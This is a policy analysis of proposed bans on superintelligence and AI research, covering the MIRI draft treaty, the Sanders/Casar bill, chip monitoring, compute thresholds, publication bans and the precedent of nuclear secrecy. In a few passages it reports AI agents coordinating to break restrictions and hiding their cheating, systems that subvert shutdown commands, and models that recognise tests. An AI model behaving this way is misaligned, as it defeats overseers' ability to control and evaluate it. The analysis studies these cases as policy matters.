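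Controls built into chips, such as the location checks and expiring licences that Aguirre proposes, could replace some inspectors. To check a location, a server at a known position sends the chip a message and times the chip's signed reply. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond and must go there and back, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This rules out distant countries but does not identify a building.

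Chips could also provide usage attestation, a signed record of what they have run. Inspectors could check the record remotely, so universities could keep their clusters on campus.

Tools for monitoring chips remotely were not ready to replace inspectors in 2025. Scher and colleagues, relying on estimates by Aarne and colleagues, expected controls that could withstand a competent government to take another two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take only months. Adding the controls to existing chips could take one or two years more, so strong remote monitoring would arrive between late 2028 and late 2032, and a treaty that began in 2027 would still need inspectors. NVIDIA took a modest step in December 2025, when it presented optional software that estimates a chip's location from its reply times.

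Security is a major objection to disabling chips remotely. The MIRI draft describes a mechanism that would let the Executive Council do this, and NVIDIA argued in 2025 that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any such kill switch. A faulty update or a stolen key could halt work at hospitals and laboratories in many countries at once.

Usage records could also expose patient data, company secrets or a scientist's unpublished ideas. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors should see only what they need. A short summary of a job protects privacy better than a copy of the program, but it gives inspectors less evidence.

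Owners' loss of control over their machines might also force computer scientists to stop modifying chips' basic software to study how the chips work. Even so, many researchers would probably prefer a locked chip in their own building to an ordinary one in a guarded building run by someone else.

### The data-centre moratorium bill

Senator Sanders's March 2026 bill takes a much blunter approach. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres but let existing ones keep running. It defines an AI data centre as a site under common ownership or operation that meets either of two tests:

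- It develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.
- It has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it can either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

The power test does not require any AI use, so it would catch many other facilities. The commercial examples here are hypothetical:

| Facility | Would the bill cover it? |
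|---|---|
| University cluster with 64 H100s, about 0.08 megawatts | Only if its AI work counts as "at scale" |
| Frontier, the liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, about 25 megawatts | Yes, even if it ran only physics simulations |
| Liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mine, 30 megawatts | Yes |
| Web-hosting centre with 20-kilowatt racks, 30 megawatts | Yes |
| Bank data centre with air-cooled 8-kilowatt racks, 30 megawatts | Only if it runs AI "at scale" |

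The definition may cover whole campuses, because it includes all the buildings on a connected site. A large research university can draw more than 20 megawatts for its laboratories, lighting and air conditioning. If it also had one liquid-cooled server, a literal reading would make the entire campus an AI data centre. The drafters surely don't intend this and could fix it by counting only the power used by computers.

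The ban on upgrades matters most to public supercomputing centres, which typically replace their machines after five or six years. The bill contains no exemption for research. It would end the moratorium only after Congress had passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills, the environment and other matters. Those laws would also have to rule out government subsidies for any AI data centre built or upgraded afterwards. Depending on what counts as a subsidy, this could remain a problem for publicly funded supercomputers even after the moratorium ended.

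Scientists abroad could lose access to equipment as well. The bill would prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. If the same definition applies, the ban would cover a foreign weather service with a large enough supercomputer.

### Measuring the burden

A one-year trial at perhaps ten university computing centres would show how much the MIRI rules burden them. The centres could record lost GPU-hours, waiting times, staff costs and how long repair approvals take. They could also run their usual simulations at several link speeds and levels of precision, which would be cheap even without a treaty.

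The trial should measure false alarms above all. Suppose a cluster runs 100,000 harmless jobs a year. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged 1% of them would interrupt 1,000 jobs, or nearly three a day. At 0.01%, it would interrupt ten a year, which one member of staff could easily handle. Inspectors would also have to include some test jobs that resemble forbidden training, since a system that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms but would miss every violation.

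Evidence about cloud services may come sooner, because companies can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that they address the threshold and how it combines linked data centres. Figures on compliance staff, rejected customers and delayed orders would show what a limit of 758 H100-equivalents costs. A limit of 16 would affect many smaller organisations, so its costs would need a separate study.

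## Drawing a legal line around forbidden research

A university can count its chips and estimate how many operations a training run will take. Research ideas can't be measured this way, so a ban on some of them has to describe in words what it forbids. A description that is too narrow lets dangerous work continue under another name, while one that is too broad makes scientists with no interest in superintelligence get permission for ordinary projects or give them up.

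### Five ways to define what is banned

| Basis of the ban | What it wrongly catches | What it misses | Can a researcher know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large models that do a single scientific task | Better methods that need less computing | Usually |
| Capability | Useful systems that are good at many things | Abilities nobody tested for | Rarely, because training has to come first |
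| Method | Harmless uses of a general technique | Techniques nobody has thought of yet | Often, if the list is specific |
| Purpose | Little, unless officials presume the purpose | Discoveries made by accident or for another reason | Yes, but it may be hard to prove |
| Approved list | Every new technique until officials approve it | Dangerous combinations of approved techniques | Yes |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability and use compute only as a proxy, but even compute is not simple to count. Their draft measures it in 16-bit-equivalent operations. If it converts other formats in proportion to their number of bits, as its formula for chips does, a climate group training in 32-bit arithmetic would use up its allowance twice as fast as a company training in 16-bit.

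A ban based on the purpose of research would interfere least with other work. The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly this way, since it allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes in quantities that fit those purposes. A similar rule for AI research would miss a lot. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, was mainly an attempt to improve machine translation, and an honest statement of that purpose would have satisfied the rule.

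A list of approved methods tells researchers exactly what they may do, but it forbids every new method by default. The MIRI draft therefore uses one only for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. People could try unlisted methods in smaller runs, provided the research itself was not on the restricted list.

### Definitions in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty defines AI as a computational system that performs "tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions" in the physical, social or digital world. Read literally, this definition covers a digital thermostat. Scher and colleagues adapted it from a US Senate bill to protect AI whistleblowers, where a broad definition does little harm because it only protects more people. They call it "possibly too broad" for a treaty, but a definition that covered only machine learning would encourage developers to seek another route to superintelligence.

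The breadth of the definition matters less for the training rules than for the research rules. The training rules apply only above a minimum of 10^22 FLOP, which is more than anyone uses to train a spellchecker. The research rules have no minimum, so a scientist with a laptop could break them.

The draft defines superintelligence itself much more narrowly, as an AI so far beyond humans that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No court could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the draft says the work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The clause has no exception for a developer who can prove another aim.

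This spares inspectors from having to establish intent, but it also applies to the lower limit. A hospital group that passed 10^22 FLOP while searching for the best settings for a diagnostic model, and didn't report it, would be in the same legal category as a secret superintelligence project.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar had not released the full text of the bill when they announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. They published the text three weeks later, and the definition of superintelligence seems to have changed in the meantime.

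The Sanders and Casar outline from 3 September covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is very close to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which METR's *AGI* describes as AI that would match or exceed human abilities in the vast majority of cognitive tasks. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, found that writers often use the field's terms interchangeably. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, so the outline could have banned it.

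The published bill sets a higher threshold. According to Stan, it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes AI that "exceeds" human ability. Under this definition, a system that only equalled people at everything would escape the permanent ban, though the temporary pause would still apply if its training took 10^25 operations or more.

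Both versions are ambiguous. They could be comparing a model with the average person, a trained professional or the best human in each field, and a model might beat the first at most tasks and the last at very few. Someone also has to decide what counts as one task. The phrase "can easily be modified" is the hardest for a developer to apply, because it depends on what other people discover later. A legal model could become illegal within days if someone published a new way to improve it.

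Another provision could reach smaller systems. According to Roll Call, the bill bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Stan, drawing on the bill's official summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign, which would lead to closer inspection of a system rather than the court action that would follow from a ban.

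Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, supports this. It says the ban covers systems that can subvert shutdown commands, and describes over 1,000 OpenAI agents that coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Axios adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating.

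A strict reading would also cover safety researchers, who sometimes train small models to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception. The sponsors probably want something milder. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and under the outline the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that developers could repair a system instead of destroying it. Limiting the precursor rule to models trained with more than 10^25 operations would protect most people the rule isn't aimed at, but small models can be dangerous too, especially in biology.

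### Five projects under both texts

| Project | MIRI draft | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| A better optimiser for weather models | Restricted if it would also improve general-purpose AI | Allowed |
| A faster way to multiply matrices | Unclear | Allowed |
| A protein language model | Approval needed above 10^22 FLOP, exemption above 10^24 | Allowed, unless it could help design biological weapons |
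| A brain simulation | Probably allowed for now | Allowed, unless it outperforms people |
| Interpretability work that improves training | Study probably allowed, the improvement restricted | Allowed on existing models |

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. The MIRI draft lists optimisers among the "methods used to create frontier models" and restricts training methods that would make general-purpose AI much better or cheaper. Most optimisers work on many kinds of network. A meteorologist who invented one would have to test it on language models to find out whether it improves them, and that test might be restricted research.

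The approved list would also restrict the meteorologist, who could test the new optimiser on small models but would need official approval to use it for a model slightly bigger than GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast was trained for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, which comes to roughly 10^22 FLOP if the chips ran at half their top speed.

Matrix multiplication is harder to classify because it is also a basic tool of physics, engineering and statistics. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two matrices, each split into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. For very large matrices, applying this method once saves nearly an eighth of the operations. If a training run consisted entirely of such multiplications, 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 10^24, making an illegal model legal without changing it.

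The drafters therefore have a reason to worry about faster matrix multiplication methods. But their list of frontier methods "includes but is not limited to" the examples given, so a mathematician could not tell whether it covered a new theorem. Many theoretical improvements also save time only on matrices too large for any computer. A sensible rule might leave the mathematics unrestricted and restrict only software that speeds up AI training on real chips. The question does not arise under the American bill, because a multiplication method is not an AI system.

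A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Biologists use such models to predict what a protein does or to design new ones. Training the largest version of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% over MIRI's cap. Without an exemption, perhaps as medical technology, a similar project would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The American bill would not restrict the model because of its size, but a model that can design useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. If the bill's precursor rule applies to systems of any size, this is the only one of the five projects that the bill threatens more than a definition of superintelligence based on chatbots would suggest.

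Whether the MIRI draft would treat work on a brain simulation as training depends on what the scientists do. Running a simulation is not training, however many operations it takes. Adjusting the strength of its connections until its activity matches recordings from a real brain might be training, because the draft's definition covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters and describes these in terms of "a neural network". A simulated piece of mouse brain that learns to find its way through a maze arguably also fits the draft's definition of AI. Scher and colleagues don't propose restricting this field now, but they want the option to do so later. The American bill would matter only if someone simulated a whole human brain. The outline would ban a perfect copy because it matched a person, whereas the published bill would apply only if the copy did better than a person, for instance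 because it ran faster.

Interpretability researchers study how a trained network produces its answers. Supporters of a ban want more of this work because it might help make AI safe. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. A Stanford team soon used tests based on this finding to design a new type of network that could handle long texts more efficiently. The MIRI draft would probably allow the Anthropic research and restrict the Stanford project. The Anthropic researchers could not have known where their work would lead, and anyone willing to break the rules could still use their findings.

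The American bill would restrict less of this research, mainly because it regulates systems. It would also stop less algorithmic progress.

### Vague crimes and long sentences

The US Constitution requires criminal laws to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what they forbid and for officials to apply them consistently. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for failing this test. That part covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, and judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court said laws may still use such phrases when a jury applies them to what someone actually did.

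The MIRI draft defines dangerous AI activities as those that "substantially increase the risk" of superintelligence. Congress would have to turn this definition into a criminal offence, and a court might accept the phrase if it applied to a defendant's actual work. But nobody has experience with superintelligence that would help them estimate this risk, as jurors can with drunk driving. A specific list of forbidden methods would be much safer in court. If the law also banned publication, it would raise free-speech questions that US courts have already faced in cases about secrets and computer code.

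Lawmakers can protect scientists who make honest mistakes by punishing only people who knowingly break the rules. The outline of the American bill would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its bans, and an attempt usually requires intent. That requirement helps innocent scientists at trial, but they could still spend years under investigation.

The maximum sentence of 20 years gives researchers a stronger reason to stay well below the line when they are unsure where it is. Suppose a researcher is training a model and knows only roughly how much compute would give it a forbidden ability. She would go ahead if her expected time in prison was no more than a month. She could then accept a 1 in 12 chance of crossing the line if the sentence was one year, but only a 1 in 240 chance if it was 20 years. The table assumes that everyone who crosses is convicted, and that errors in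 locating the line follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Typical error in locating the line | Safety margin, one-year sentence | Safety margin, 20-year sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times below the line | 1.3 times below |
| Threefold | 4.6 times below | 18 times below |

The harsher sentence makes a researcher give up a wide range of legal work if she doesn't know where the line is, but makes little difference if she does. She would give up less in practice because offenders often escape conviction. Universities may be more cautious than their staff, since the outline threatens organisations with a "corporate death penalty" and a university's lawyers would see little reason to risk that for one paper.

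These losses also fall on the wrong people, because careful scientists abandon harmless projects while those who think the danger is imaginary and the police are incompetent carry on.

### Thresholds already in force

Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but crossing one creates duties instead of a ban. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York has passed a similar law.

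A crude threshold does less damage in regulations like the EU's than in a ban. If the EU classifies a harmless model as risky, the developer faces paperwork and costs, whereas the same mistake under a ban ends the project. The EU also lets developers argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, which MIRI's presumption about superintelligence does not allow. EU law exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

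MIRI's drafters could exempt the weather and protein models by applying their cap only to models that are both large and general. The European Commission's guidelines make a similar distinction. They generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A model that only forecasts the weather does not qualify, even if it took more compute than that.

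Developers might then disguise a general model as a narrow one. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing, because the MIRI draft already gives them access to the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and protein sequences are easy to tell apart from web pages. But a two-part test would not help with the optimiser or the matrix method, because both are useful for general and narrow models alike.

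### A body that answers questions

Scher and colleagues don't expect to get the definitions right on the first try. They point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't contain its inspection rules either. Each country negotiates those with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under their draft, the Technical Body would propose changes to definitions, and its research division would answer scientists who asked whether their work was allowed.

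US export controls show that a legal line like this can work reasonably well. Their technical categories are complicated, and people who wilfully violate the controls face up to 20 years in prison. But a company can ask the Commerce Department how the rules classify its product. Under the regulations, the department should answer within 14 days, though it can take longer.

The number of questions should be manageable. If a tenth of the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences each asked one question a year, and each answer took an expert two days, the Technical Body would need about 64 full-time experts. Finding them might be difficult, because the people best able to judge the work are the ones whose research the treaty restricts.

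Incentives are a bigger concern. An official who approves a dangerous project could be blamed for a catastrophe, but hardly anyone would notice a useful discovery that never happened. Officials would therefore tend to refuse requests unless someone reviewed refusals as carefully as approvals. Scientists would also have to trust officials with unpublished ideas, and they would need a guarantee that nobody could prosecute them for relying on written approval, even if the Director-General tightened the rules the next day.

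Governments could test the system before passing any law. They could give several teams of reviewers the same 500 research proposals, including hard cases like the five above, and compare the answers. The raw agreement rate would be misleading, because two reviewers who each approve 90% of proposals at random will agree 82% of the time. A 90% agreement rate would therefore be less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and agreement on the hard cases might be no better than chance.

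The teams should also judge new proposals whose results nobody knows yet. After two or three years, other experts could check how many rejected projects turned out to be harmless and how many approved ones made general-purpose AI much cheaper. If reviewers missed most of the important advances, the research ban would harm science considerably and do little to keep the compute cap from going out of date. If they caught most of them, rejected few harmless projects and answered within a couple of weeks, the drafters' reply would be convincing.

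## Banning the publication of algorithms and efficiency research

The MIRI draft is meant to stop people from developing, publishing or teaching some AI methods. Scher and colleagues think limits on chips would eventually fail without these restrictions. How much a publication ban would slow AI development depends on where developers get their ideas, and the leading companies now publish fewer of theirs.

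### Three reasons for banning research

Scher and colleagues worry that methods will improve steadily and sometimes suddenly, and that an approach other than deep learning might need very few chips.

Algorithms improve steadily, which makes a fixed limit on chips weaker every year. To prevent that improvement, a ban would have to cover a great deal of ordinary research. Scher and colleagues would include any research on pre-training, post-training or inference that might make AI cheaper to train or more capable.

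Much of that research may matter little. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the computing. They attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If they are right, officials could ignore thousands of minor papers and lose little. But nobody knows beforehand which papers will be major, and these estimates extrapolate from models with fewer than 30 million weights.

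Inspectors could see steady progress coming and adjust the limits, but they might get no warning of a sudden jump in efficiency. Scher and colleagues estimate that one such jump, the transformer, cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the saving depends on scale. An older LSTM network needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and by extrapolation about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. To prevent such jumps, a ban would have to cover exploratory work whose results nobody can predict. The draft would also have each government set up a secure system for reporting and containing unexpected discoveries.

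Approaches other than deep learning include genetic algorithms, which vary programs and keep the best ones, and older kinds of AI built on hand-written rules. If one of these worked on an ordinary computer, no realistic limit on chips could stop it. A ban would have to cover small teams in fields that have little in common. Scher and colleagues give no evidence that any such approach is close to success.

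A compute cap alone might slow research, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would slow it dramatically, and that governments would probably need other measures too. *The Closing Window* (2026) also expects that holding AI back for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research.

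### What Article VIII forbids

Article VIII of the draft treaty divides restricted research into controlled work, which can continue under supervision, and banned work. Governments would have to prevent banned research. They also could not assist it by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing", supplying controlled tools or chips, or helping people collaborate. The list is long because a company might otherwise split a project between countries, for example by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

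At a public university, the clause would rule out a government grant for a banned project, a doctoral thesis on it and a lecture about its results. "Hosting" seems to refer mainly to chips, but it could also include holding a conference or running a website that stores papers. The clause does not cover controlled research, so scientists could apparently still publish it.

The clause binds governments, so each country would need its own laws to restrict private journals, companies and bloggers. The draft lets each country set the penalties, provided they are a sufficient deterrent. A footnote suggests that governments explore extending the definition of "crimes against humanity" to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence to everyone else's detriment.

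Article VIII has no exception for results published before the treaty. It restricts "improvements", which presumably means methods better than those already known, so a lecturer could still explain the transformer. It would be harder to decide whether the restriction covers a promising method published a month before the treaty that hardly anyone had tried. Officials could also move a topic from controlled to banned, which might force a student three years into a doctorate to start again.

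### How a published idea becomes a better model

The optimiser Muon shows how quickly an idea can spread. Keller Jordan and collaborators developed it in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They posted the method and code online, where anyone with a few chips could check them. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed two adjustments to work well in larger models, but then roughly halved the computing required for training. By July, Moonshot had used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. That run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times MIRI's cap.

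The cap would have prevented Moonshot from training Kimi K2, but not Jordan from inventing Muon. A publication ban would have kept the method from Moonshot, at least for a while. But Jordan later joined OpenAI, so a ban that covered only publication might have left OpenAI as the only company with the method.

Withholding a method does not always keep it secret for long. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning but gave few details. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. Once rivals know that an approach works, they know where to look. This is only one case, though, and DeepSeek might have taken longer if OpenAI had also kept the result secret.

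### How much progress still depends on open papers

AI conference research has become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The number of papers a year grew tenfold between 2014 and 2024, to about 12,000, and the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

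By contrast, the companies with the strongest models have become less open about their research. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, from its annual survey of AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems. Google DeepMind tightened its publishing rules in 2025, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Slashdot. One DeepMind researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

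Open-weight models are becoming less informative too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data made up over 79% of open-model downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

Anthropic's redactions to a recent outside review show how much companies value their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide the missing material and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

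Anthropic's explanation resembles MIRI's argument for secrecy, but White acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial reason. Anthropic keeps using the methods it withholds, whereas the MIRI draft would bar everyone from using them to build stronger models.

Nobody outside the companies can measure how much of their progress comes from open papers. A simple formula shows why it matters. Suppose methods improve threefold a year, and open papers supply a share s of that progress on a logarithmic scale. If a publication ban removed this share and nothing else, the yearly improvement would fall to

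3^(1 − s)

The last column of the table shows how long MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would take to shrink to one, if regulators tightened it to keep pace.

| Share of progress from open papers (s) | Yearly improvement under a publication ban | Years until the limit reaches one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 25 |

A frontier company with thousands of researchers may be near the top of the table, while a small group with a hidden cluster is probably near the bottom because it has to get most of its ideas from other people. A publication ban would therefore do more to keep small clusters harmless than to slow the leading companies, unless the companies' secrets leaked.

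Automated research would weaken the ban further. White's letter says Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's estimate that its models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research. A company that can run thousands of AI researchers needs other people's papers less, and inspectors would have to monitor what existing models are working on.

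### What science would lose

Scientists would lose a way of finding mistakes. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data, but it recommended too little data. DeepMind researchers published a better rule in 2022, and others later traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Under the MIRI draft, publishing the correction might have been illegal, because it let developers train general-purpose models with much less computing.

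Results are also easier to confirm when scientists share code as well as data. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that came with code and data, but only five of 15 that came with data alone. Because the samples are so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from 49% to 97% for the papers with code and from 15% to 58% for the others. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

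Safety research would suffer because some safety methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published an early version in 2017, partly as a way to make AI do what people want. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. A reviewer could reasonably have called the method a safety advance or a large gain in efficiency. If officials banned such work instead of supervising it, outside safety researchers couldn't study it.

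The effect on teaching depends on how officials define an improvement. Basic AI knowledge is already widespread, since about 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course alone, and a ban could not undo that. It would hardly affect introductory classes, but it would affect advanced students, who learn by trying to improve current methods. Many of them later work in medicine or climate science, so those fields would have fewer people who understand recent techniques.

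Some efficiency research mainly saves electricity. If a new method cut the power needed to run existing models by a fifth, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts would save about 175 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly what 16,000 American homes use. The savings would add up, because under the draft people are expected to go on using today's models, perhaps for decades. Article VIII doesn't explicitly restrict more efficient inference. But many models give better answers if they can compute for longer, so more efficient inference can also make them more capable, which would give officials a reason to restrict it.

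People who work in secret would gain a relative advantage. Their progress would slow without new ideas from open research, but law-abiding scientists would slow down more. Whether that is acceptable depends on which danger is the main concern. Scher and colleagues care mainly about how capable the most advanced AI is, so for them slowing everyone helps. A government that fears a rival's secret project cares more about that relative advantage. It would also be hard to reassure, because countries may not let inspectors into classified research programmes, as *The Closing Window* notes.

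Inspectors would lose information too. Anyone can now follow the NanoGPT speedrun and see roughly how fast small-scale training is improving. Under a ban, officials would have to learn this from informers, interviews and tests of new models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes looking for unexplained gains in what models can do, but adds that researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which can make the results less reliable.

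### What a ban would gain

The main benefit of a publication ban is that new algorithms spread more slowly. If only five people know an idea, it can't be used to improve thousands of models, and most researchers could not develop it further without colleagues, funding and chips.

A law could also change what researchers consider acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares concede on the If Anyone Builds It website that some people might share results through underground networks. They expect these networks to get far less funding than academic AI does now, and they expect police to pursue them much like someone enriching uranium in a garage. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

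This norm would work best if scientists believed the danger was real. Many don't, and might see the law as censorship. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* says regulating algorithms means threatening to arrest people who publish papers or code, and considers a neutral limit on hardware a better compromise in theory. Such a limit would move the burden back to people who own computers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) acknowledges that controlling ideas could spare AI users from regulation, but rejects this as a main strategy because of the lost benefits, the difficulty of knowing which ideas matter and the "extreme risks of abuse".

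### Delays, reviews and funding conditions

Governments could delay publication instead of banning it. If methods improve threefold a year, a six-month delay means outsiders need about 1.7 times as much computing power as people who know the latest methods. The gap stays the same, so after ten years outsiders have nine and a half years of progress. A delay slows progress only if researchers have to wait for one another's work. If each advance normally took a year and built on the one before, a six-month wait would reduce the yearly improvement from threefold to about 2.1-fold. Researchers inside a large company wouldn't have to wait for their colleagues' results.

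Review before publication would be more selective, and the United States already uses it for some nuclear research and patents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes it for high-risk organisations and researchers, perhaps with automated classifiers to speed it up. Suppose a classifier screened the 12,000 papers that the five leading conferences publish each year, and 2% of them contained restricted results. If it caught 95% of the restricted papers and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would stop 228 restricted papers and 588 harmless ones. It would miss 12 restricted papers, and one of those could describe an advance as important as the transformer. Review would also need to cover work published outside conferences, such as Muon, which first appeared online without a conference paper.

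Funding conditions are the mildest option. A public research agency could refuse to fund certain topics, or require grant holders to delay publication, without imposing criminal penalties. It could also pay researchers to work on something else. Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful research. But funding conditions have little effect on companies that pay for their own research, and companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

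An American ban would also leave out much of the open literature. Stanford HAI counts 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek could keep publishing methods that American universities had to withhold.

The companies already have some evidence on whether these options suffice. An independent auditor could list the methods behind several frontier models, record where each idea first appeared, and estimate how much computing it saved. The companies could keep the methods confidential and let the auditor publish only the share that came from open papers. If that share were small, delaying academic papers would do little to slow the companies.

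Researchers could also compare methods that companies published immediately with methods they withheld, such as those under DeepMind's embargo, and measure how long outsiders took to develop equivalents. If outsiders usually needed several years, an embargo could achieve much of what a ban would. If they needed only a few months, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, governments that wanted a lasting halt would have to restrict the research itself or keep tightening the limits on chips.

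## What nuclear secrecy and cryptography controls did to open research

The United States has twice tried to stop the publication of dangerous ideas. From 1946 it controlled nearly all knowledge of atomic energy, and from the late 1970s it tried to control cryptography, the science of secret codes. Both sides of the dispute over AI research cite these cases. The nuclear controls lasted, though limits on uranium and plutonium probably did more than secrecy to slow the spread of bombs. The cryptography controls mostly failed and left many internet users with weaker security.

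### Physicists who censored themselves

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. In February 1939, weeks after news that neutrons could split uranium, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers on the subject because he feared a German bomb. The attempt failed, which Quist's *Security Classification of Information* attributes partly to poor communication with the French team. In June 1940 a committee of American physicists began reviewing fission papers before publication. Journals would print the sensitive ones later, under their original dates, so authors kept the credit.

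A paper withheld from publication reported American measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had seen the American results.

The physicists' silence is probably the best historical example for people who want AI researchers to stop publishing. But the physicists were few, shared a fear of one enemy and had to keep quiet for only about five years, while AI researchers are far more numerous and less united, and a halt could last decades. The physicists also benefited from a German mistake that nobody could have counted on.

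### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress made wartime secrecy permanent law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret as soon as someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government, and it stayed secret unless officials released it. This became known as the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine. Quist notes that, in principle, a scientist could discover something and have no right to possess it.

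People who passed on restricted data could go to prison for ten years if they had reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help another country, and they could be executed if they intended harm.

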